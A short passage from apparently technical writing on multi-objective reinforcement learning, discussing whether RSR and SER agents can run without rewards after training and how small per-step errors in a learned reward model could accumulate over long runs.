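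An agent that doesn't need a record of past rewards, such as an RSR agent or an SER agent that may randomise and has one discount factor, can run without rewards after training. For deterministic SER agents, the method of Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley already records expected rewards, so the agent can keep using its reward model after training. But this method has the weakness shown by Space Traders in random environments.

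The note by Vamplew and Foale reports no experiments, so it is unclear how well reward models would work over long runs. Small errors could add up. If a model overestimates one objective by 0.01 at every step, that objective's recorded total is 10 too high after 1,000 undiscounted steps. An agent that keeps the recorded totals level would then leave that objective's true total 10 below the others. Nobody seems to have measured how large such errors are, or whether an agent trained with the reward model learns to allow for them.
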